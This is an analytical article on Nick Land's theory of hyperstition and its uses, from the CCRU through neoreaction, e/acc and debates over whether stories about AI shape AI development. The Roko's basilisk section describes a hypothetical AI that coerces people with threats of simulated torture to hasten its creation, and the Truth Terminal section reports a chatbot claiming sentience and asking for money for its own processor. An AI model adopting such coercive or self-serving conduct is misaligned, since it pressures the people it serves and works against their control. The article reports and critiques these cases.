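# Hyperstition: Nick Land's idea of self-realising fictions and its use in debates about AI

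## What Land and the CCRU meant by hyperstition, 1993–2009

A hyperstition is an idea or fiction whose spread helps bring about what it describes. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective formed at Warwick University in England in 1995, developed the term in the late 1990s. Its central figure, the philosopher Nick Land, gave the plainest account of the idea in a 2009 interview. In debates about artificial intelligence, people now use the word for two claims: that stories about AI change what people build, and that text about AI changes how models trained on it behave. Both claims are much more modest than the original theory, in which the future acts on the past.

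Land, later known as a writer of the neoreactionary right, lectured in continental philosophy at Warwick and had published one book, on the French writer Georges Bataille. The CCRU began as a research unit for his colleague Sadie Plant, a cyberculture theorist, and Land took over when she left in early 1997. In *Renegade Academia* (1998), the music journalist Simon Reynolds found the group working from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa, estranged from the philosophy department. According to the CCRU, the department's official line was that the unit had never existed. Its members mixed the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari with cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), cyberpunk novels, jungle music, numerology and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft.

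Land and the CCRU wrote much of this as theory-fiction, which presents philosophical claims through stories, invented documents and invented scholars. One invented scholar was Professor Barker, who had a "Geo-Cosmic Theory of Trauma". Land told Reynolds that the group had learned vastly more from Barker than from supposedly real teachers. Land also held that every great philosopher produces an important fiction, and called Marx "obviously a science fiction writer". The foreword to the CCRU's *Writings 1997-2003* (2015) says that nobody is in a position to accept attribution for the work. Because of the fictional style and the lack of attribution, readers often cannot tell which sentences anyone meant to assert.

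### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Half a century earlier, the American sociologist Robert Merton had described the ordinary version of the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank fails.

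Merton gives no figures, but suppose the bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $20 million in cash and $85 million in good loans. It is solvent, and it can pay everyone who asks as long as depositors want no more than 20% of their money at once. If the rumour leads them to withdraw 25%, the cash runs out and the bank must sell loans quickly. At 70 cents on the dollar, the whole loan book fetches $59.5 million, against the $80 million the bank still owes after paying out its cash. The bank is now insolvent, even though its borrowers are as reliable as they were before the rumour. A depositor who expects less than 20% of deposits to be withdrawn can safely stay, while one who expects more has reason to withdraw, so whichever belief enough depositors hold turns out to be correct.

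Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false idea come true. He confined the effect to human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal", or self-defeating, prophecy, which fails because people act on it.

Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, argues that a belief fits Merton's idea only if a different belief would have produced a different result. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well as a result. If the pupil would have done well anyway, the teacher's belief was already true and not self-fulfilling. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved get the causal order wrong and think the belief was true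 from the start. Hyperstition differs from Merton's idea on this point, because the people who practise it know that they are working with a fiction.

### The four-part definition

The CCRU defined a hyperstition as an element of effective culture that makes itself real. The group also described it as a fictional quantity that works as a time-travelling device, a "coincidence intensifier", and a "call to the Old Ones".

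"Effective culture" means culture considered in terms of what it does, whether or not it represents anything accurately. Hype is the model for this kind of culture. In his essay "Hypervirus" (1995, reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, 2011), Land describes products that trade on what they will become, and remarks that anticipating a trend accelerates it. Some readers take "hyperstition" to combine "hype" with "superstition", while others hear only the prefix "hyper".

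The time-travelling device is a picture of the future that alters the present from which that future will come. The CCRU gave the fair example of share prices in the dot-com boom, which stood for profits nobody had yet made but drew real money into companies. *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, by O'Sullivan, describes the device as a vision thrown back "to engineer its own history", which leaves open whether anything literally travels.

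O'Sullivan treats the intensifying of coincidences as a side effect. As a fiction starts to come true, people notice more matches between it and the world, much like the meaningful coincidences that Carl Jung called synchronicity. The Old Ones come from Lovecraft's stories, where they are beings older than humanity and indifferent to it. In the CCRU's mythology, such beings are the true source of the ideas that humans think they invent. Commentators who want a usable concept tend to leave this part out, but its role in the theory is to move authorship away from people. O'Sullivan argues that in Land's own essays the inhuman author is capitalism.

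### *Lemurian Time War*

The fullest worked example of hyperstition is the CCRU's *Lemurian Time War*, a story in the form of an intelligence report with footnotes. An informant, William Kaye, tells the CCRU about his employer Peter Vysparov, an occultist with a private library in New York. The novelist William Burroughs visits the library in December 1958 and finds an old picture book, *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*. He falls into a trance and remembers writing it as an old man, decades in the future. The real Burroughs published a story with that title in *Omni* magazine in 1987. Kaye insists that the library's manuscript is in the handwriting of Captain Mission, a pirate of about 1700, and that the text shaped Mission's career. A secret organisation called the Board has ordered Kaye to contain the damage.

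The story forms a loop in which nobody composes the book. In 1987 Burroughs writes what he read in 1958, which was Mission's transcript of a volume that was already old and was dated 1987. A footnote compares this to closed time-like curves, hypothetical paths through spacetime that return to their own past, on which future causes make the past what it was. The Board is content with a closed loop, in which nothing can turn out differently. Burroughs spoils the plan by changing the ending in a later book, and the loop opens into a spiral.

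Kaye says that Vysparov's reading group, the Cthulhu Club, had coined hyperstition for "fictions that make themselves real". In Kaye's theory, reality consists of fictions, meaning consistent systems of signs that condition what people perceive, feel and do. Writing is therefore a kind of magic, which Kaye defines as the use of signs to change reality.

Kaye takes pains to distinguish hyperstition from the postmodern view that there is no reality outside texts, which it resembles. He says postmodernists think the line between real and unreal does not matter, while practitioners of hyperstition care about "degrees of realization" because a fiction that makes itself real has to pass from unreal to real. For example, an invented currency would have different degrees of realization if nobody accepted it, if a few enthusiasts traded it, and if people could pay their rent with it. Kaye offers no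 scale for measuring these degrees. The CCRU did not always maintain the distinction between real and unreal. In a 2001 message, it wrote that a universe, a religion and a hoax do not differ in principle.

This practice goes with an attitude called "positive unbelief", which means treating every account of reality as provisional in order to act. An ordinary sceptic would instead hesitate over what can be known. In the story, positive unbelief is opposed to the One God Universe, a fiction presented as the only truth, which works only while people believe it. When Burroughs repeats the old motto "nothing is true", Kaye takes him to mean that no single version of reality has authority, not that nothing is real.

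### Land's 2009 answers

Land explained hyperstition plainly, if briefly, when Delphi Carstens asked for a definition that an academic supervisor could follow. In the interview, which Carstens published in *Hyperstition* (2009), Land calls it "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". Positive feedback is a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause, as when the queue outside Merton's bank leads more people to join it. Unlike a superstition, which is merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps to make itself true by existing as an idea. Land gives three examples.

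The first example is economic confidence, which works the same way as Merton's bank. Expectations of growth encourage the spending that produces growth, and pessimism discourages that spending. The second example is cyberspace, an idea that began in fiction, chiefly William Gibson's novels. Land says the idea helped attract the investment that turned it into a technology.

The last example is Jerusalem. By treating the city as holy and destined for a special part in world history, the monotheistic religions ensured that people would fight over it, govern it and build in it until it had such a part. Land does not discuss a limit that this example shows, which is that a hyperstition can make true only the claims that human action can bring about. Centuries of devotion can make Jerusalem important, but they cannot make it true that God chose the city.

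Later in the interview, Land returns to the Old Ones. He says that beliefs condense into realities from the human perspective, but that from the Old Ones' perspective human minds are "mere incubators" for intrusions into historical time. In his account, a hint arrives from the future along a path that people call technological progress.

### Capitalism as an invasion from the future

Land had worked out that second perspective sixteen years earlier, before the CCRU existed, in *Machinic Desire* (1993), though the essay does not use the word hyperstition. It begins with the replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, artificial people who pass as human, and builds its argument on two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to cancel departures from a set temperature. Land reads Freud's pleasure principle as the same sort of device, one that returns an organism to rest, and he regards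 families and states as larger devices for keeping things as they are. Positive feedback amplifies departures. His main example is capitalism, whose growth, in his account, drives further growth and dissolves the traditions that might slow it.

Land writes that what humans take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which must build itself from materials belonging to the human order it will replace. His precedent is a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, which assembled pieces of DNA until DNA could copy itself without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that a comparable handover from living things to machines had begun. In Land's version, humans play the part of the clay, because they assemble a successor while pursuing profit for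 their own reasons.

Parts of the essay describe a mechanism familiar to economists, in which expectations about the future affect prices and credit now. A lender who expects computing to be profitable in ten years, for example, finances chips today. Land goes further, writing that desire runs on "control circuits passing through outcomes yet to come" and denying that either mechanical causes or purposes can explain such circuits. In "Circuitries", another essay from the period, he says that negative feedback makes a loop in time, while positive feedback loops time itself.

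### Two readings and their difficulties

These texts support a modest reading and a strong one. On the modest reading, people act on an idea of the future and later events come to resemble it, so every cause comes before its effect. On the strong reading, the later event is one of the causes of the earlier idea. Moioli (2020), in *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, finds something like the modest view in Luciana Parisi, another member of the CCRU, for whom it is people's present image of the future that influences events. He attributes two stronger theses to Land: that the future is as fully given as the past, and that it interferes with the present. Moioli adds that Land, in his later book *Templexity* (2014), rejected naive stories of time travel. On this account, the future reorganises what precedes it without any machine or messenger going back.

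One complaint about the theory is that it is underdeveloped, and Land partly concedes this. He told Carstens that hyperstition turns lies into truths under "favorable" circumstances "whose exact nature requires further investigation". That leaves out basic details, such as which fictions succeed and how many people must act on them. The bank example, by contrast, explains why withdrawals of 19% are harmless and withdrawals of 21% are not. A Chicago doctoral dissertation, Martel (2021), still offered to elaborate theories of how hyperstition works "for the first time".

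A more damaging objection is that the theory gives no way to tell a hyperstition from a coincidence. Novelists have imagined thousands of machines. Some will resemble later inventions by luck, and others because the novelist and the engineer had read the same research. Anyone who counts only the matches will find many apparent hyperstitions. Cyberspace may be one such case. Moioli points out that there is no proof that the internet's developers took anything from Gibson, and that the link looks compelling only in retrospect. Treating coincidences as a sign of hyperstition makes this problem worse. Land also told Carstens that the hidden number patterns in ordinary language carry their signals only as long as people do not use them deliberately, which rules out any test of the patterns.

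The best reply in Land's own words is that hyperstition depends on "the sensitivity of the object to its postulation". Some things, such as banks, change when people posit them, while others, such as comets, do not. Land insists that the object keeps its independent reality, so he is not saying that thinking something makes it true. He never turned the phrase into a method, but it suggests Biggs's test, which is to change the belief and see whether the object changes. Biggs describes how researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise, then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. No one can run such an experiment on the past influence of Gibson's novels, but one can still ask whether investors cited them and what similar firms did without them. On the modest reading, then, the objection does not refute the concept, but anyone who claims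 a particular case has to prove it.

An object's sensitivity to what people postulate about it does not support the strong reading, because their present beliefs are still the cause. Evidence for the strong reading would have to be an idea whose content depended on a later event in a way that no information available at the time could explain, and the CCRU produced such an idea only in a story. A process can reach the same end from many starting points without being caused by that end. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, but the slope beneath it moves it at each moment. The same objection applies if a defender says that the end of a runaway process explains its route because many starting points lead there. The CCRU might have answered that it was practising hyperstition and did not need a theory. That is reasonable for a group of artists, but if hyperstition is supposed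 to have effects, we can still ask whether they occur.

### Who coined the word

The origin of the word is uncertain, partly because the CCRU wanted it to be. O'Sullivan says that Land coined it at the CCRU. Carstens (2010), in a second piece called *Hyperstition*, credits the group with the word and Land with the four-part definition. Carstens traces the definition to a publication called the *Catacomic* and dates it to 1995. That date looks wrong, because the Orphan Drift Archive's *Meshed Katacomic* records the publication as being from 1999, printed in 100 copies with text by the CCRU to accompany a London exhibition.

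The word was in use by 1998, when the CCRU published *Cybergothic Hyperstition* under the name Iris Carver. In spring 1999 the group's journal ran a special issue called *Digital Hyperstition*. Reynolds's long report of 1998 does not mention the word, which suggests that it was not yet the group's watchword. The idea had other sources besides Land. Marques's *Um Estudo em Práticas Hipersticionais* (2023) points to the doctoral thesis of Mark Fisher, a CCRU member and later a well-known critic, who wrote of "hyperfiction", fiction that becomes real and acquires an agency of its own. The surviving documents do not show which member thought of the word "hyperstition".

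## How the word spread from theory to neoreaction and AI meme culture, 2004–2026

In June 2004, members and associates of the CCRU began discussing hyperstition on a public blog called Hyperstition. Mark Fisher announced the blog in *HYPERSTITION BLOG* (2004), a notice on his site, k-punk. The first posts came from the philosopher Reza Negarestani and from Linda Trent of "Miskatonic Virtual University", named after a university in Lovecraft's stories. Fisher promised more posts from Land and others, and referred newcomers to *Lemurian Time War*, which had just appeared in a collection about Burroughs.

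The blog kept the CCRU's mixture of theory and fiction, but readers used its ideas selectively. Within ten days Technoccult (2004), a blog about technology and the occult, compared hyperstition with the comics writer Grant Morrison's "hypersigil", a long work of art meant to act as a spell. Someone creates a hypersigil for a purpose, whereas in Land's theory human minds only incubate ideas that come from elsewhere. Many later users of the word have been closer to Morrison, treating hyperstitions as something people create deliberately.

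In 2011 *Fanged Noumena* collected two decades of Land's writings in one volume. Its editors, Maya Kronic and Ray Brassier, had both known him at Warwick. The book kept the whole theory, including the Old Ones, but presented it as Land's own philosophy, although the ideas had developed in a group that refused to say who wrote what.

### Hyperstition as a tool for the left

Alex Williams, a British political theorist, wanted to keep Land's idea that fictions can become real through feedback loops without treating an inhuman force as their author. In 2013 he and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for left-wing accelerationism, which proposed using the technology developed under capitalism for egalitarian ends. In an essay for the art journal e-flux, Williams defined hyperstitions as "narratives able to effectuate their own reality through the workings of feedback loops". He thought people had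 come to equate modernising with privatising and outsourcing, and that the left needed an attractive picture of a different modern future to change this. For example, if enough people expected automation to shorten the working week, unions might bargain for shorter hours, parties might promise them, and firms might buy the machines that made them workable.

Williams rejected Land's belief that capitalism would produce radical novelty if people stopped interfering with it. He wrote that capitalism now offered only slightly better consumer gadgets amid political inertia. He argued that people would therefore have to choose a direction, and he called the aim "collective self-mastery".

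Armen Avanessian and Anke Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, kept more of the CCRU's strangeness. They still describe hyperstition as thinking from a future position, and their main example is *Hyperstition* (2016), a film that Avanessian made with Christopher Roth. In the film, a man who introduces himself as Suhail Malik speaks from 2026 about a summer school held in Berlin in 2014. He says that people now remember the school mostly through the film, so a later work has reorganised an earlier event. This backward influence is modest, because it only changes people's memories of 2014.

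Land had said that hyperstitions speed up tendencies towards chaos, but Avanessian and Hennig argue that people can "navigate" the process. They dismiss the CCRU's lemurs as slightly adolescent games with sorcery. They also drop the rule of anonymity, because they think someone may need to answer personally for a hyperstition. They say reactionary hyperstitions spread fear and panic, while emancipatory ones build confidence and cohesion.

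That test does not work well. Land's first example of a hyperstition was economic confidence, which a stock-market bubble builds without emancipating anyone. Avanessian and Hennig also say that one can speak of a progressive effect only if reality does change in an emancipatory way. An activist therefore cannot use the test to choose a story beforehand.

The left-wing version fundamentally conflicts with Land's. In the 2025 interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, Land told Monica Sobchak that "We don't control the current" and that people can only exercise agency by cooperating with it. If he is right, a left-wing hyperstition is a contradiction, because the people who think they are choosing a future are carrying out someone else's. But his 2009 definition of hyperstition as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture does not settle who controls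 the circuit. Someone who starts a rumour about a bank can foresee that customers will rush to withdraw their money. The effects of a story about the future of work over thirty years are much harder to foresee, so Land's doubt has some force even for people who reject his metaphysics.

Williams's version drops the time travel and most of the mystery, which leaves something close to what political parties call a vision. It has not been very successful by its own standard either. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined "accelerationism", wrote in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that the movement seemed to have disappeared or been overtaken by more urgent debates.

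### Neoreaction and the brake on acceleration

Land took the idea in the opposite direction. After leaving Warwick he settled in Shanghai, and in 2012 he began a series of essays called "The Dark Enlightenment". They organised into a system the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democracy with a state run like a company. People came to call this school of thought neoreaction. Racial theory is also a large part of it, and Land contributed to that part.

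The part of neoreaction that matters most for hyperstition is "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the progressive consensus of universities, media and civil service. In 1993 Land had described families and states as devices that hold back capitalism's runaway growth. Twenty years later he described the Cathedral as serving the same function, defining it as whatever would be needed to prevent "acceleration into a techno-commercial Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence escapes human limits.

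The magazine *Compact* argues from such passages that Land never stopped being an accelerationist but changed his view of the obstacle. Any account of Land's successful predictions should also include the CCRU's failed ones. In 1995 Land told the *Guardian* that "a really big upheaval" was coming in 1996, and the group later placed similar hopes in the millennium bug. The dot-com crash followed, and then Facebook, where people used their real names and ordinary identities.

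Neoreaction also created a problem for the theory. If the future is already assembling itself from the present, it should not matter much what professors and journalists believe. By treating the Cathedral as an effective brake, Land conceded that widely held beliefs can delay the outcome, perhaps for a long time. This concession strengthens Williams's case, since beliefs strong enough to slow a process might also steer it.

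### Haider's argument and Roko's basilisk

Shuja Haider connected neoreaction, AI and hyperstition in *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), an essay for Viewpoint Magazine. He began with a post from 23 July 2010 in which a user called Roko asked readers to imagine a future superintelligent AI that wants to have come into existence as early as possible. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, overseen by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

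Such an AI cannot send anything back to 2010, but people in 2010 can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it, some of them will help, and it will arrive sooner. In Haider's telling, the AI recreates the offenders as simulations and tortures them for ever. People who have never heard the argument are safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not know about it. Forum users therefore named it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that killed anyone who saw it. Yudkowsky attacked Roko's reasoning the next day, but also complained that the post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

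Haider calls the basilisk a hyperstition because the prediction is supposed to bring about what it predicts. Frightened readers might work on AI, and the AI might later find Roko's post in the text it learned from and adopt the plan. Haider adds that this text will include H. P. Lovecraft as well as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that a machine may not distinguish between them as people do. This is an early form of the claim that text about AI changes how AI behaves.

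The basilisk has the structure of a hyperstition, but there is little sign that it has worked as one. Haider reports panic and "terrible nightmares" on the forum, so the idea affected its readers. To meet the definition, it would also have to bring the punishing machine closer to existence, for instance by frightening some of those readers into working on AI.

People have good reasons not to give in to the threat in Roko's argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people cannot change when it was built, so an AI that cares only about consequences would gain nothing by it. The argument depends on an AI that carries out the threat anyway, because people in the past would have predicted that it would. It also depends on those people predicting the AI's conduct well enough for the threat to affect them. A reader can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who did help, perhaps because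 it resents having been made. Someone with no reason to think one of these AIs more likely than the other has no reason to obey either.

The basilisk is therefore best described as a candidate hyperstition that has not come true. Even if it did, it would not support Land's strong reading, in which the future acts on the past, because Roko's readers in 2010 were moved only by their own thoughts about a future AI.

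Haider argues more broadly that the beliefs of people who build machines end up in the machines, so the politics of Silicon Valley matters to everyone. He cites Michael Anissimov, who was MIRI's media director before becoming a neoreactionary publisher, and a claim on the right-wing site Breitbart that neoreaction grew out of debates on LessWrong. Haider's own dates count against the Breitbart claim, because Yarvin published his first manifesto on a different blog in April 2007, more than three years before Roko's post. Yudkowsky described himself as "actively hostile to neoreaction".

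Haider uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in March 2016, as evidence that beliefs get into machines. Users taught it to deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Haider concludes that machine learning is a case of hyperstition, but this uses the word too broadly. A chatbot that repeats a lie does not make it true, and a biased program becomes a hyperstition only if its output changes the world to fit the bias. A program that wrongly labels someone a future criminal might do that if the person lost a job because of the label and turned to crime for lack of work.

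### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", coined "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, for the view that people should develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. In his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê describes the movement as a radical faith in the inventions produced by capitalist competition. It spread more through posts, jokes and slogans than through essays. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes an anonymous supporter who told readers to "just build", whether a family, a startup or a spaceship, and promised that "Existence will take care of the rest."

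E/acc comes closest to hyperstition in slogans like this, which present acceleration as inevitable. An investor who believes that rivals will build a technology anyway has a reason to fund it now, and an official who believes that nobody can stop it has less reason to try. If enough people reason this way, the technology arrives quickly and the slogan looks like a correct forecast. Yet the slogans are also calls to action, which would be pointless if acceleration would happen whatever people did.

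The movement's best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen lists Land among his "patron saints", and his central image, the "techno-capital machine", uses the vocabulary of Land, who wrote in the 1990s of a "planetary technocapital singularity". Like Land, Andreessen describes technology and markets as a single engine of growth.

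But Andreessen reverses Land's conclusion, writing that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it works for us. Land's best-known line from 1994 is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and Lê stresses that Land found this joyous. In *Merchants of Death*, Ali Breland also traces e/acc to Land but reports that its current proponents distance themselves from him. These proponents kept the positive feedback and the sense of momentum, but dropped human extinction and the idea that the future is the real author.

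Lê also writes that technology industry figures aligned with e/acc helped return Donald Trump to the presidency in 2024 through donations and constant meme-posting. Because the same people supplied both, it is hard to separate the effect of the memes from that of the money.

### Truth Terminal

In 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal gave this culture a more measurable case of hyperstition. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, had already set up Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two AI models talk to each other endlessly. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, both were copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Ayrey trained another model, Truth Terminal, on their conversations and other material, including crude internet humour, and gave it an account on X.

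Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the bot's launch to 17 June 2024. By 7 July the bot was posting about a "goatse singularity", part of a mock religion based on goatse, an obscene picture that internet users tricked one another into opening. It also claimed to be sentient. Andreessen took an interest, and the bot asked for money to pay for its own processor, among other things. On 9 July he sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin.

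Accounts differ on what the money was for. The headline of Aidan Walker's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (2024), published the next day, described Andreessen as paying for the launch of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. The bot had pitched a token to him, but in a statement printed by DL News, Andreessen called the money an unconditional research grant and said that he owned none of the coin that eventually appeared. Somebody else launched that coin, GOAT, on 10 October, three months after he sent the money, and the bot then endorsed it.

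GOAT's price rose fast. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* put its market capitalisation above $150 million by the following Monday and above $225 million a day later. Blockworks reported figures of just under $300 million and, in its timeline, $450 million. The timeline lists the last figure under 10 October, the launch day, but it was the value at the time of writing. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so a billion coins come to $450 million if the latest one sold for 45 cents, even if buyers have spent only a fraction of that. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* put the bot's own wallet at a little over $500,000 when GOAT's market capitalisation was near $300 million.

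On the modest reading, this is a fair example of a hyperstition. A machine produced a joke religion, people spread it, and the joke became an asset traders would pay for, although the religion's prophecy, the singularity, did not come true. The price of a memecoin depends almost entirely on what buyers think other buyers will pay, so it is at least as sensitive to belief as the deposits in Merton's bank.

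The AI had human help in bringing all this about. According to Protos, Ayrey admitted that the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. Andreessen chose to send the money, an outsider created the coin, and traders bid up its price.

### Land's return to notice

In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn said on Tucker Carlson's popular show that people in the AI industry were trying to conjure demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Carlson puzzled over a printout of the numogram, a diagram that the CCRU drew in the late 1990s and that Flynn described as a tool for divination.

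Compact then asked Land whether he really had so much influence. Land said that he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also thought that Flynn and Carlson had the direction of influence backwards. They imagined that a strange thought of his had passed into Silicon Valley, but he said, "That stuff is coming back to us." When Sobchak asked whether the CCRU's lemurs were allegorical, he said that they were not metaphors and were closer to "time-traveling AIs from the future".

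So Land still holds the strong reading, and his reply means that no evidence about influence can count against it. He can say that hyperstition is at work if engineers have read him, and that the future reached them by another route if they have not. Negarestani, who helped start the Hyperstition blog, made a more general complaint of this kind in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

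Land is more willing to admit error about politics. He told Compact that Trump's return to office had been a shock and that he could not claim "prophetic vindication" from it. He has a better claim in computing, because his 1994 essay favoured neural networks over AI built from explicit rules, and neural networks became the dominant approach. The forecast was good, but its accuracy doesn't show that the essay helped cause the outcome.

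Other writers disagree about how much Land matters to the people who build AI. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* claims that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a worn copy of *Fanged Noumena* and that the people building the future are listening to its author. It gives no sales figures, and its firmest evidence is Andreessen's tribute. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* is much more sceptical. It grants that Land was right to see capital as a force beyond any individual's control, but treats the fascination with him as a "veil" over ordinary problems such as weak labour protection and speculative investment.

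The *New Yorker* published a profile in February 2026. Land and Yarvin, whom journalists had paired for more than a decade, met for the first time that month. Lê's Aeon essay followed in June. Lê had written most of his book on Land in 2017 and 2018, before the wave of press attention, and he takes a middle position. Mind Matters's *Future?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Land's ideas are now meeting mainstream politics and technology culture "in distorted and partial forms". He means both e/acc and the white supremacists who use "accelerationism" for terrorism meant to start a race war, and he argues that neither group shares Land's indifference to human survival.

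Lê's position fits the evidence best. Andreessen's manifesto shows that a powerful investor admires Land and borrows his language. But Andreessen favoured new technology long before he wrote it, and he rejects the part of Land's philosophy that most alarmed Carlson. To show that Land had a larger influence, someone would have to find a decision about AI that a company or investor would have made differently without him.

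## Whether stories of AI doom and utopia change what people build, 2023–2026

Land's influence is a small part of a wider claim that the stories people tell about AI help to produce the AI they describe. For example, a founder might read about superintelligence and start a company, an investor might fund it, and officials might remove obstacles because they think the technology is coming anyway. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that narratives set the terms on which people negotiate over AI and eventually have material consequences. Few would dispute this in general, but it is hard to show in a particular case.

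A case passes if the story came before the outcome, people acted on the story, their action made the outcome more likely, and the outcome would have been less likely or later without the story. The last condition, Biggs's requirement, is the hardest to check, because an investor who reads a novel about robots and then funds a chip factory might have funded it anyway for the profits.

### A theory that changed its market

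A case from finance comes close to passing in full. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the theory of option pricing that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published in 1973. (Merton's father was the sociologist who described the self-fulfilling prophecy.) An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a set date. The theory calculates its value, mainly from the share's current price, the time left and how much the price tends to swing.

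Suppose a share costs $100, its yearly volatility is 20%, and interest rates are zero. Under the theory, a one-year option to buy the share for $100 is worth $7.97. If the option trades at $11, a trader who trusts the theory sells it, buys some of the shares as protection, and expects to keep about $3. As more traders do the same, their selling pushes the option's price down towards $7.97.

MacKenzie found that something like this happened in Chicago, where an options exchange opened in 1973. Prices there at first differed widely from those the theory predicted. Black sold traders sheets of calculated values, which they used to spot overpriced or underpriced options, and within a few years market prices had moved close to the theory. Lower trading costs also helped narrow the gap. MacKenzie calls the effect in which people's use of a model makes the market more like the model "Barnesian performativity",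 after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

He also describes the reverse, "counterperformativity". In the 1980s fund managers used option theory to design "portfolio insurance", which limited losses by selling shares as prices fell. The theory assumes that prices move smoothly and that no trader's sales move the market. When many funds followed the same rule in October 1987, their selling probably deepened a crash in which American shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day. Option prices have departed from the theory ever since, because traders now charge more for protection against another crash.

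MacKenzie could compare the prices calculated from the theory with actual prices before and after traders adopted it. Nobody has comparable figures for stories about AI, so claims about their influence rely on the dates of events and on what people say influenced them.

### Altman on Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky had spent much of his career warning that such AI could kill everyone. Altman said in the full tweet, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". According to the newspaper DT Next, Altman also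 suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

Smoking Robot read the tweet as a retort, since Yudkowsky had criticised Altman on the same site two months earlier. But other evidence supports parts of the tweet. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

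The story therefore came first, and at least one founder says he acted on it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then set off a rush among its competitors, so acting on the story plausibly brought powerful AI closer.

It is less clear whether AGI would otherwise have come later. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that his company Webmind was already trying to build AGI in 2000, when Yudkowsky visited its New York office and urged the staff to consider stopping. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had worked there. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some company would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky, though perhaps not as soon.

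Altman's testimony supports the case as an account of how OpenAI began, but the larger claim, that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI more than anyone else, is only an assertion. People have tried to build such a machine, as his warning assumed they would, but the catastrophe he predicts has not happened.

### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the United States had to reach it before China, and that the government would end up running the effort. Critics replied that American officials who believe they are in a race will speed up, and that Chinese officials who see this will do the same, making the essay look prophetic.

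Aschenbrenner answers in the essay that he is mainly describing what governments will do once they notice how powerful AI has become. He also thinks that a large American lead would make the race safer, because a laboratory that is two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem, which a two-month lead would not allow. But an essay can start a race that its author meant only to describe, and his second argument accepts the race and disputes whether it is harmful.

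In March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" appeared three months later and mentions a plan of that size. This makes it less likely that the essay helped cause the Stargate data-centre project, as some admirers claim. OpenAI and its partners announced that project at the White House in January 2025, with a planned budget of $500 billion. The essay may still have made politicians friendlier to the project, but nobody has identified a decision that depended on it. The person who most clearly acted on the essay was Aschenbrenner, who started an investment fund with the same name. By 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, while four large technology companies planned to spend over $300 billion that year, mostly on data centres.

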